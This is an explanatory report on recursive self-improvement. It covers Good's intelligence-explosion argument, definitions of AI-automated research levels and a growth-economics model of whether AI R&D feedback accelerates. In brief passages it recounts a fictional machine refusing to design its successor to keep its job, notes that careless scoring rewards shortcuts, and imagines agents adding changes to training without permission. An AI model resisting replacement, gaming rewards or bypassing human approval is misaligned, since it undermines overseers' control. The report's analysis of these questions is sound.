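# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI development: what it would mean for AI systems to design their successors

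## What recursive self-improvement means and how a frontier model is built

Recursive self-improvement means artificial intelligence (AI) systems improving the AI systems that come after them. It raises the question of whether an AI system could design the model that replaces it, and what would follow if it could. This was a thought experiment for decades, but it became a practical matter when developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, began handing parts of their research to their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 a person will more likely than not be able to tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and have it do so on its own.

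### Good's argument and the origin of the term

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

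Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected an explosion once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and spend a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

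Good also answered two objections. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good answered that anyone able to build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

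Good's argument is weakest in the step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion". That step needs the premise that each gain in design ability yields a further gain large enough to keep the process going. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the names later writers gave this premise. The philosopher David Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis in 2010, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in 2013. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines may well keep designing their successors while progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good's argument and adds that a shortage of some other input could also stop the explosion.

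The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the argument it describes. Cunningham and colleagues could not establish its origin but credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it, and perhaps coining it, in writings from 2001 onwards. He used it together with "seed AI", meaning an AI designed to understand and modify itself. His emphasis differs a little from Good's. Good wrote mostly about machines designing other machines, and treated self-modification as the fallback for a selfish machine. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells the argument as one about machines smart enough to make themselves smarter.

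Yudkowsky also made a prediction about speed. According to a summary of his December 2008 post, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to produce progress at anything like a human pace. The term appears in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book-length exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. What developers now describe looks more like Good's version, because a new model comes out of a new training run, but this doesn't settle whether it would move at the speed Yudkowsky predicted.

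### What people now mean by it

Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, say that conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. Everyone agrees that the term involves feedback, in which more capable models help to improve models further. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

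A laboratory can meet one of these definitions and not another. If researchers choose every experiment, but AI tools make them faster each year and the faster work yields better tools at a rising rate, the laboratory meets Lambert's condition but not Favaro and Clark's. If a model builds its successor unaided but each generation takes longer than the one before, the laboratory meets Favaro and Clark's autonomy condition, but growth is slowing, so it fails Lambert's. The any-feedback usage covers both cases, but it also covers much else, since almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement at some point.

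In *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) defines two versions of recursive self-improvement: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which productivity gains at the AI laboratories compound. He puts the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60%. He thinks the prosaic version has already started at Anthropic, and his main evidence is an eightfold rise in the code that staff merge into the company's codebase. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, because a single large gain from better tools would also raise the volume of code, and compounding requires that the gain lead to further gains.

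In this report, recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving their successors. A successor is the next model that a developer trains, so a running model that rewrites its own prompts or tools has not made one. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when it needs no human and "partial" while humans still set directions or judge results. Clark's maximalist version is full, and what he reports at Anthropic is partial.

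The definition doesn't specify how fast AI improves. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI progress speeds up while outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed. "Intelligence explosion" means very fast, runaway growth in capability, which in some mathematical models becomes infinite in finite time.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs score better on some measure. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Nearly every step involves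 both.

To prepare training data, developers gather text, code and images and remove duplicates and junk. They also choose the mixture, including the ratio of code to prose, the languages, and the share of material written by other models. A model can grade documents in bulk. Choosing the mixture is harder to automate, because it depends on what the finished model should be good at and because developers can see its effect only after training a model on it.

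**Architecture** is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has and how information passes between them. All current frontier models use a layout called the Transformer. Anthropic observes that years pass between ideas as big as the Transformer or the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes any one piece of text. In between, researchers make many smaller choices about the network's size, its components and the rule that updates its weights.

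**Trial runs.** Developers don't have enough computing power to test every idea at full size. Researchers instead train small models with and without a change, compare them, and extrapolate using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The standard one, Chinchilla, predicts a model's error on text from the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Researchers also have to decide which ideas to test, how large to make each run, whether a small gain is real and when to drop a line of work. They call this judgement research taste.

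Results from small runs can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report 2025 estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress was about 1.5 times a year in small models and 2.5 times at the frontier, which suggests that some improvements help only at scale. Finding out whether an architectural idea works therefore takes a lot of time and compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with such ideas than with tasks that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster.

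In the **large training run**, also called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole dataset. This takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. By then the developer has committed to the data and the architecture, and a mistake can waste much of the run. The remaining decisions are when to start, whether to go back to a saved copy of the network when the prediction error suddenly jumps, and when to stop.

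**Reinforcement learning.** The pretrained network continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, and a careless rule rewards shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. Models can also write tasks and scoring programs. An AI system that also chose which ones to use would help determine how its successor behaves and how capable it is.

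**Evaluation.** Staff test the model's skills and safety, often at several points during training, and decide whether it is better than the previous model, what to fix and whether to release it. Much of the testing is easy to automate, but it is harder to automate decisions about which results to trust, and these affect what staff work on next.

**Infrastructure.** All of this depends on software that spreads the calculation over many chips, recovers from failures and schedules jobs. The causes of faults can be obscure. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs because of one debugging flag. Success is usually easy to measure, since engineers can see whether a job runs and whether a program gets faster. But some gains are limited. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel, the low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip,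 already runs at 50% efficiency, so improving it can at most double its speed.

At each of these steps, AI could do work that people have specified or make the decisions itself, and only making the decisions comes close to designing a successor.

### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and two measures of capability

Developers use compute, or computing power, in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, who warn that figures for models since 2024 are scarce. Experimental compute goes into trial runs and takes the larger share of research compute. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts it at 90%, with the other 10% going to final training runs. Inference compute is what finished models use when they run, including as research assistants. Almost no figures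 for it are public. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level, so the size of that share can't be calculated.

A developer can also train a more capable model on the same chips by using better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it triples if a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute. Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives "effective compute", and on the simplest assumption, doubling either one has the same effect on capability. Efficiency is central to recursive self-improvement because an AI system could raise it without new chips, by finding better methods.

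Estimates of its growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining alone, and two for the whole training process, 3.5 times (2025) and 10 times (2026). Over three years, a rate of 3 compounds to a 27-fold gain and a rate of 10 to a 1,000-fold gain. Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The rest is hard to settle from outside because developers seldom publish how much compute their recent models took.

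Measuring capability itself is no easier. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and it now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR could determine only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. The measure has therefore become least informative about the strongest models. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half of the 12-hour tasks, although Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability.

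The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Its points have no natural meaning, but they can be related to compute. The relationship that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's work implies that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. The index cannot measure how much more research a model can do for each extra point, because benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

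## The difference between assisting AI research and directing it

People use "AI builds AI" to describe both a model that repairs a training script and a model that decides what its successor will be. The phrase covers four kinds of work: carrying out a task someone else has specified, choosing the method, choosing the question, and deciding what goes into the next model.

Anthropic describes much of this range through the careers of its own staff. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve work. Anthropic places Claude partway up this range. In engineering, people still set the goal but no longer need to specify the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people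 at running a well-specified experiment, but it remains much weaker at choosing goals.

Deciding what goes into the next model matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it is separate from choosing research questions. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, could pick its own question and answer it well, yet leave the successor unchanged because nobody adopts the result. A program can also determine part of the successor without choosing the question. Developers have long used automatic searches to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights. The winning value goes straight into training, but people choose which setting to search, over what range and by what score.

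In AI-assisted research, AI carries out work while people decide the goal, the method or whether to accept the result. In AI-directed development, AI chooses what to try in training or architecture, and those choices shape the model the developer builds.

### Levels of automation

The most detailed scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier developer, such as watching a training run for faults, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic adopted the scale for its own R&D Automation Index, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. In Epoch AI's wording they amount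 to this:

- AL0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- AL1, marginal: AI is handy now and then for looking something up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but the work and the people doing it stay the same.
- AL2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- AL3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
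- AL4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- AL5, autonomous: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement.

At AL4, a person requests the work and can refuse the result, so an AI that "leads" the work does not set its direction, even though the leader of a project ordinarily would. Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 therefore refers to execution and method.

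Epoch AI and Anthropic define AL5 differently. An agent that solves a given problem without help would meet Epoch AI's definition. According to Mint, Anthropic's definition also requires the system to identify the problem, determine what work it calls for, and deploy the solution. Anthropic does not claim AL5 for any of the work it has measured, but because its definition is more demanding, some of that work could still meet Epoch AI's.

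Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also tried to list tasks that need taste separately, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them. A single such decision can affect the next model more than weeks of monitoring for faults, so the share of tasks at a given level is a poor guide to who controls the outcome. The list could also go out of date, because AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research.

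OpenAI uses job titles instead of levels. Its "automated research intern", as the company defined it in September 2026, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people set the research priorities. This is roughly AL3 or AL4, depending on how much of the method people supply. OpenAI also wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI describing this researcher as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". That description doesn't specify whether the researcher would choose its own topics, or whether anyone would have to approve its findings before the next model used them.

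### One invented change, level by level

Attention is the part of the Transformer that lets a network use other pieces of a text while processing each one. Standard attention compares every piece with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Suppose someone proposes sorting the pieces into groups and making full comparisons only within the groups that look relevant. If this works, the next model can process long documents with less compute, but if the sorting is poor, the model will miss facts it should have used.

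Before a change can enter a frontier model, it has to go through trial runs, and someone has to decide whether to risk the final training run on it.

People make all the decisions at AL0, AL1 and AL2. At AL0, a researcher proposes the mechanism, the team tests it, and the head of the architecture group accepts it. The head of research can veto it. At AL1, the researcher also asks a model whether anyone has published something similar. At AL2, a model writes parts of the code and draws the charts, but the researcher sets the size of every trial run and checks all the work.

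At AL3 the researcher still proposes the mechanism and specifies the trials, while an agent writes the code, launches the runs and tabulates the results. The researcher then notices that all the trials used short texts, where the new mechanism is unlikely to fail, and orders trials on longer ones. The agent has done most of the testing, but the group head and the head of research keep the power to accept and to veto.

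At AL4 the researcher asks only for a way to process long documents with less compute and no loss of accuracy. The agent considers several candidates and proposes the grouping mechanism, so the idea that may shape the successor comes from the AI. The agent then designs the trials and reports back. The researcher approves the report, the group head accepts the mechanism for the next model, and the head of research can still veto it.

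Whether AI is now directing development depends on how the approval works. If the group head studies the evidence and turns down half of what the agents propose, people are still choosing the architecture. If proposals arrive faster than anyone can read them and the group head approves nearly all of them, the agents are choosing it. A project could be at AL4 in either case.

At AL5 in Epoch AI's sense, the researcher could still pose the problem, and the agent would then propose, test and choose a mechanism alone. In Anthropic's sense, the agent would first notice from evaluation results that long documents are a weak point. It would then invent the mechanism, test it, accept it and add it to the training recipe without waiting for permission. The head of research might still be able to cancel the run, since full recursive self-improvement is compatible with a veto that goes unused. But it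 would also require AI to handle the data, the reinforcement learning, the evaluations and the rest of the design in the same way, and one attention mechanism is a small part of that design.

A real project would probably mix the levels. Agents might run the trials at AL5 and interpret them at AL3, while people decide at AL0 whether to commit to the final run. An average of these ratings would not show that people made the most expensive decision alone.

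### Removing the AI and removing the people

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published on Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how much progress would be lost if either people or machines disappeared. She starts with farming, where losing tractors and other machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and losing people would cut them by 100% because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

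If AI doubles the pace of research in a laboratory, removing the AI would halve the rate of progress, but removing the people may still stop progress entirely.

Cotra defines three milestones from these losses. AI reaches adequacy once removing the people would reduce output by less than 100%, meaning AI can make at least slow progress alone. It reaches parity once removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. People can still contribute a lot after parity. For example, AI is past parity if removing it would reduce progress by 80% and removing the people would reduce it by 60%. AI reaches supremacy once removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, since a person who overrules the computer makes its play worse. Cotra applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants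 that AI runs on, for a total of six.

She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She admits that this threshold is arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

Removing AI from a laboratory would show how much the laboratory depends on it, but not whether it directs the research, since a laboratory also depends on electricity. Removing the people would be more informative. If good research continued without them, AI must be choosing the questions and accepting the results. If research stopped, that would not prove that people had been directing it, because agents might choose every feature of the next model and still rely on an engineer to restart crashed jobs.

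Nobody is likely to run the second test on a whole laboratory. Cotra thinks current agents would fail it because they would get catastrophically stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance research a little over several years. AI may become adequate without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it.

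### Why a large share of the code is weak evidence

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. This figure satisfies neither test. Without Claude, staff would write the most important code themselves and drop much of the rest, so the company would not necessarily lose 80% of its progress. Some of the code, such as the exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that Anthropic mentions, was written only because Claude made it easy. Progress also depends on compute for trial runs, which the company would still have.

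At Anthropic, engineers direct and review the work while Claude writes the code. Without engineers, Claude would receive fewer requests, or none, and nobody would judge the results. Similarly, compilers produce nearly all the machine instructions that computers execute, but they do not decide what software to build.

The fact that people still do a job does not mean that AI cannot do it. An agent might be able to run a research project unaided but take ten times as long as a researcher working with agents, in which case the laboratory will keep the researcher. Even after agents overtake people overall, people may be better at some subtasks. A failed final training run is so expensive that a manager may want a person to check the plan even if the agent's plans are usually sound. A company may also want a named person to answer for a decision about safety.

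Human code review can slow the self-improvement loop. Claude already checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, but human review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Anthropic could speed up the work by having people review less, even if the model did not improve. A rise in measured automation can therefore come from more capable AI or from a company's willingness to reduce human review.

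### How the scales compare

Several other definitions concern what AI would be able to do, whatever work people give it. Cunningham collects a number of them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best researcher's job, also much faster and more cheaply. Eth and Davidson (2025) use ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) to mean systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden gave ASARA a demanding numerical definition, requiring AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

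Researchers also classify self-improving systems by loop closure, which ranges from loops that include a human to loops that run without one. This measure is hard to interpret without knowing what the loop improves. For example, a model that rewrites an answer until it passes an automated check is in a closed loop, but it changes only its own output. Other loops change the model's weights, the evaluator that scores the model, or the research process itself. A closed loop that improves the research process comes closest to full recursive self-improvement, provided its results are used to build a successor.

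The table shows who does each kind of work under each definition. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the matter.

| Term | Concerns | Carries out the task | Chooses the method | Chooses the question | Decides what enters the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Current practice | People, with little or some AI help | People | People | People |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Current practice | AI, in large part | Mostly people | People | People |
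| AL4, "leads" | Current practice | Mostly AI | Mostly AI | People | People |
| AL5, Epoch AI's wording | Current practice | AI | AI | Open | Open |
| AL5, Anthropic's wording | Current practice | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Automated research intern | Ability | AI | Open | People | Open |
| Automated AI researcher | Ability | AI | Open | Open | Open |
| Superhuman coder | Ability | AI, for code | AI, for code | Open | Open |
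| Superhuman AI researcher; ASARA | Ability | AI could | AI could | AI could | Open |
| Adequacy | Ability | AI could, barely | AI could, barely | AI could, barely | AI could, barely |
| Parity | Ability | AI could, with a loss | AI could, with a loss | AI could, with a loss | AI could, with a loss |
| Supremacy | Ability | AI, better alone | AI, better alone | AI, better alone | AI, better alone |
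| Fully closed loop over research | Practice in one system | AI | AI | AI, within the loop | Open |

The definitions agree most closely on carrying out tasks. They differ on who chooses the research question, and several do not specify who decides what goes into the next model. A developer could therefore correctly announce an automated researcher by its own definition while people still made every decision about the system's successor.

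### Whether there is a "self" that improves

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A swarm of agents consists of many copies with the same training. Without varied input from outside, he argues, such a system resembles a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and its choice of tasks converges instead of opening up new ones. What people call self-improvement happens where someone has replaced human judgement with an automatic signal for a particular task. The signal needs a source and some way to be changed. Salvaggio holds that a model cannot yet produce equally good signals across the different layers of its own architecture. He accepts that models have improved greatly at code, but attributes this to training on answers that a program can check, and doubts that the gains extend to everything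 else self-improvement would need.

He has a good case about the word "self-improvement". Even a model that designed its successor without help would itself stay the same. In the attention example, the agent, the researcher who posed the problem and the program that scored the trials all contribute to the new model, and it would be arbitrary to call any one of them the self.

Better models can speed up research, and faster research can produce better models, even when no machine works on itself and a person chooses every question. The economic accounts that Cunningham collects describe the feedback this way. Davidson and colleagues (2026) write about two kinds that don't require a machine to work on itself: technological feedback, in which an advance in one field of research speeds up others, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for further growth.

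METR has twice made a point that supports this reply. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that staff attributed this mainly to assistance and much less to fully autonomous contributions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

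Salvaggio's point about signals still holds despite the reply, because bad judgement weakens feedback whatever we call it. Suppose the agents test the new attention mechanism only on short texts, and no researcher is there to notice. They will adopt a mechanism that fails on long documents, and the model they build with it will be worse at reading the long experimental records it needs to design its successor.

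## When the feedback loop would sustain its own acceleration

### Better designers, harder problems

A successor with excellent judgement may still make slower progress than the model that designed it, because that model has already found the easy improvements. Suppose the first AI system able to design a model halves the compute needed for training. Its successor does research twice as fast, but the next halving needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long. Progress slows even though each system in this series designs a better one, as Good supposed.

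Good's argument therefore needs what Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He wrote that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not much better at design, or if returns diminish. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the gains never stop but add up to only about 21%.

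The thesis doesn't account for time. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, growth is exponential but its rate is constant. For the rate to rise, the percentage gains would have to get larger or the generations would have to take less time to build. "Capacity to design" also conflates the designer's skill with the difficulty of the remaining problems. A standard model from growth economics treats these separately.

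### The Jones equation

The model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity is a constant a, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^a, which is about 1.41 when a is 0.5.

The economist Charles Jones published his model of innovation in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. The improvement in efficiency per unit of time is then

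dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of improvement with respect to labour. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, 1−β, is the elasticity of improvement with respect to the efficiency already reached. It combines two opposing effects of past discoveries, which give researchers better tools but also leave harder problems.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate. Growth speeds up with a constant staff only if 1−β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists have found values of 1−β well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress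 doesn't sustain its own acceleration in this way.

### Adding AI to the research staff

In Jones's equation, only people do research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and helps produce further improvements in efficiency. In their model, efficiency affects research both directly, through the tools and problems that past work leaves behind, and indirectly, through more capable models.

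To find the strength of the indirect path, they multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. Then 1% more efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.4% through the models. Adding the direct path gives the total elasticity, E:

E = direct elasticity + (elasticity of improvement to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency)

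The loop sustains its own acceleration if E is greater than 1 while staff and compute stay fixed. Growth is measured as a percentage, so once efficiency is 10% higher, the yearly improvement must also be 10% larger to keep the growth rate constant, and more than 10% larger to raise it. If the direct elasticity in the example is 0.4, E is 0.8. If models then became twice as useful in research, so that 1% more capability raised the rate of improvement by 1.6%, E would be 1.2.

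If E is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before, because it has to add twice as much efficiency and the rate of improvement is 2^E times as high. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.15 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| Sixth doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
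| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 7.7 years |

At E = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, with about 6.7 of those years coming after the first doubling. No real technology could do this, because efficiency on fixed hardware must have some physical limit. The elasticities may also fall long before that limit is reached, which would make the acceleration temporary.

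E determines how the pace of progress changes, but not the initial pace. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings at E = 0.8 take about 20 months, so even a slowing loop could produce a thousandfold gain in less than two years. At E = 1.01, with a first doubling of one year, ten doublings would take 9.7 years, and few people would notice any acceleration. Progress can also speed up when E is below 1 because developers hire more people and buy more chips.

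### A threshold of 15% per ECI point

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. They assume that capability speeds up algorithmic progress only by adding to this effort. E is then greater than 1 when

return to research × elasticity of effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

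If efficiency grows steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return about 1. They base the figure for effort on estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

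The last factor needs a scale for capability, which is defined here as e raised to the power of the ECI, so one more point multiplies capability by about 2.7. This scale is convenient because an elasticity of 0.1 becomes a gain of roughly 10% per ECI point, and the choice of scale cancels out of the final product. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e, or 4.5 points per doubling. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is also about 6.5.

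The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 successive gains of 15% roughly double research effort. When the return to research is 1, twice the effort is just enough to achieve the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last.

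Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the gain per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at that time. For current uplift (how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it), they use the fourfold figure that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The three factors then multiply to a little under 0.6, just over half of what the loop needs to sustain its own acceleration. Reaching that threshold over the same 16 points would have required roughly tenfold uplift.

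### How firm the two percentages are

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey very likely overstates uplift, and they note that labour is only one input to research. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the fourfold gain took more than 16 points, which would also lower the average.

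An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain per point is still 9%, but the gain rose from about 6% to about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The condition depends on how much the next point of capability would increase uplift, which we can't estimate by comparing one survey with a starting value of zero.

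The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. The table applies the same formula to other plausible inputs.

| Assumption | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effort triples | 1.1 | 13% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, effort triples | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency triples, but research inference grows 100-fold in six months and averages 10% of spending | 0.6 | 27% |

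If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7%, and the 9% figure would mean that the loop already sustains its own acceleration. One reason to take the tenfold estimate seriously is that, like the 3.5-fold one, it covers the whole training process, which seems the better match for an index that scores finished models.

The last row shows why spending matters. Research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. The weights make no difference if staff, experimental compute and inference all grow at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues in effect assume. But OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to coding inference makes that assumption doubtful. The 10% in the table is illustrative, since nobody outside the laboratories knows the true share. If efficiency also grew faster over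 those six months, the return would be higher and the threshold lower.

Spending shares give another way to estimate how much capability adds to research effort. If a laboratory divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds equally to research effort, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The effect of one ECI point on research effort is then the percentage of extra model copies it is worth, multiplied by inference's share of spending. Older estimates imply that a point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on inference to reach the threshold. At 15%, it would barely reach the threshold even if it spent the whole budget on inference.

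This result favours the sceptics more than the survey does, but the evidence for it is poor. The figure for copies comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Extra copies also can't substitute for a model that can do something its predecessor couldn't do at all. And managers' spending reflects what they believe AI is worth, and they may be wrong.

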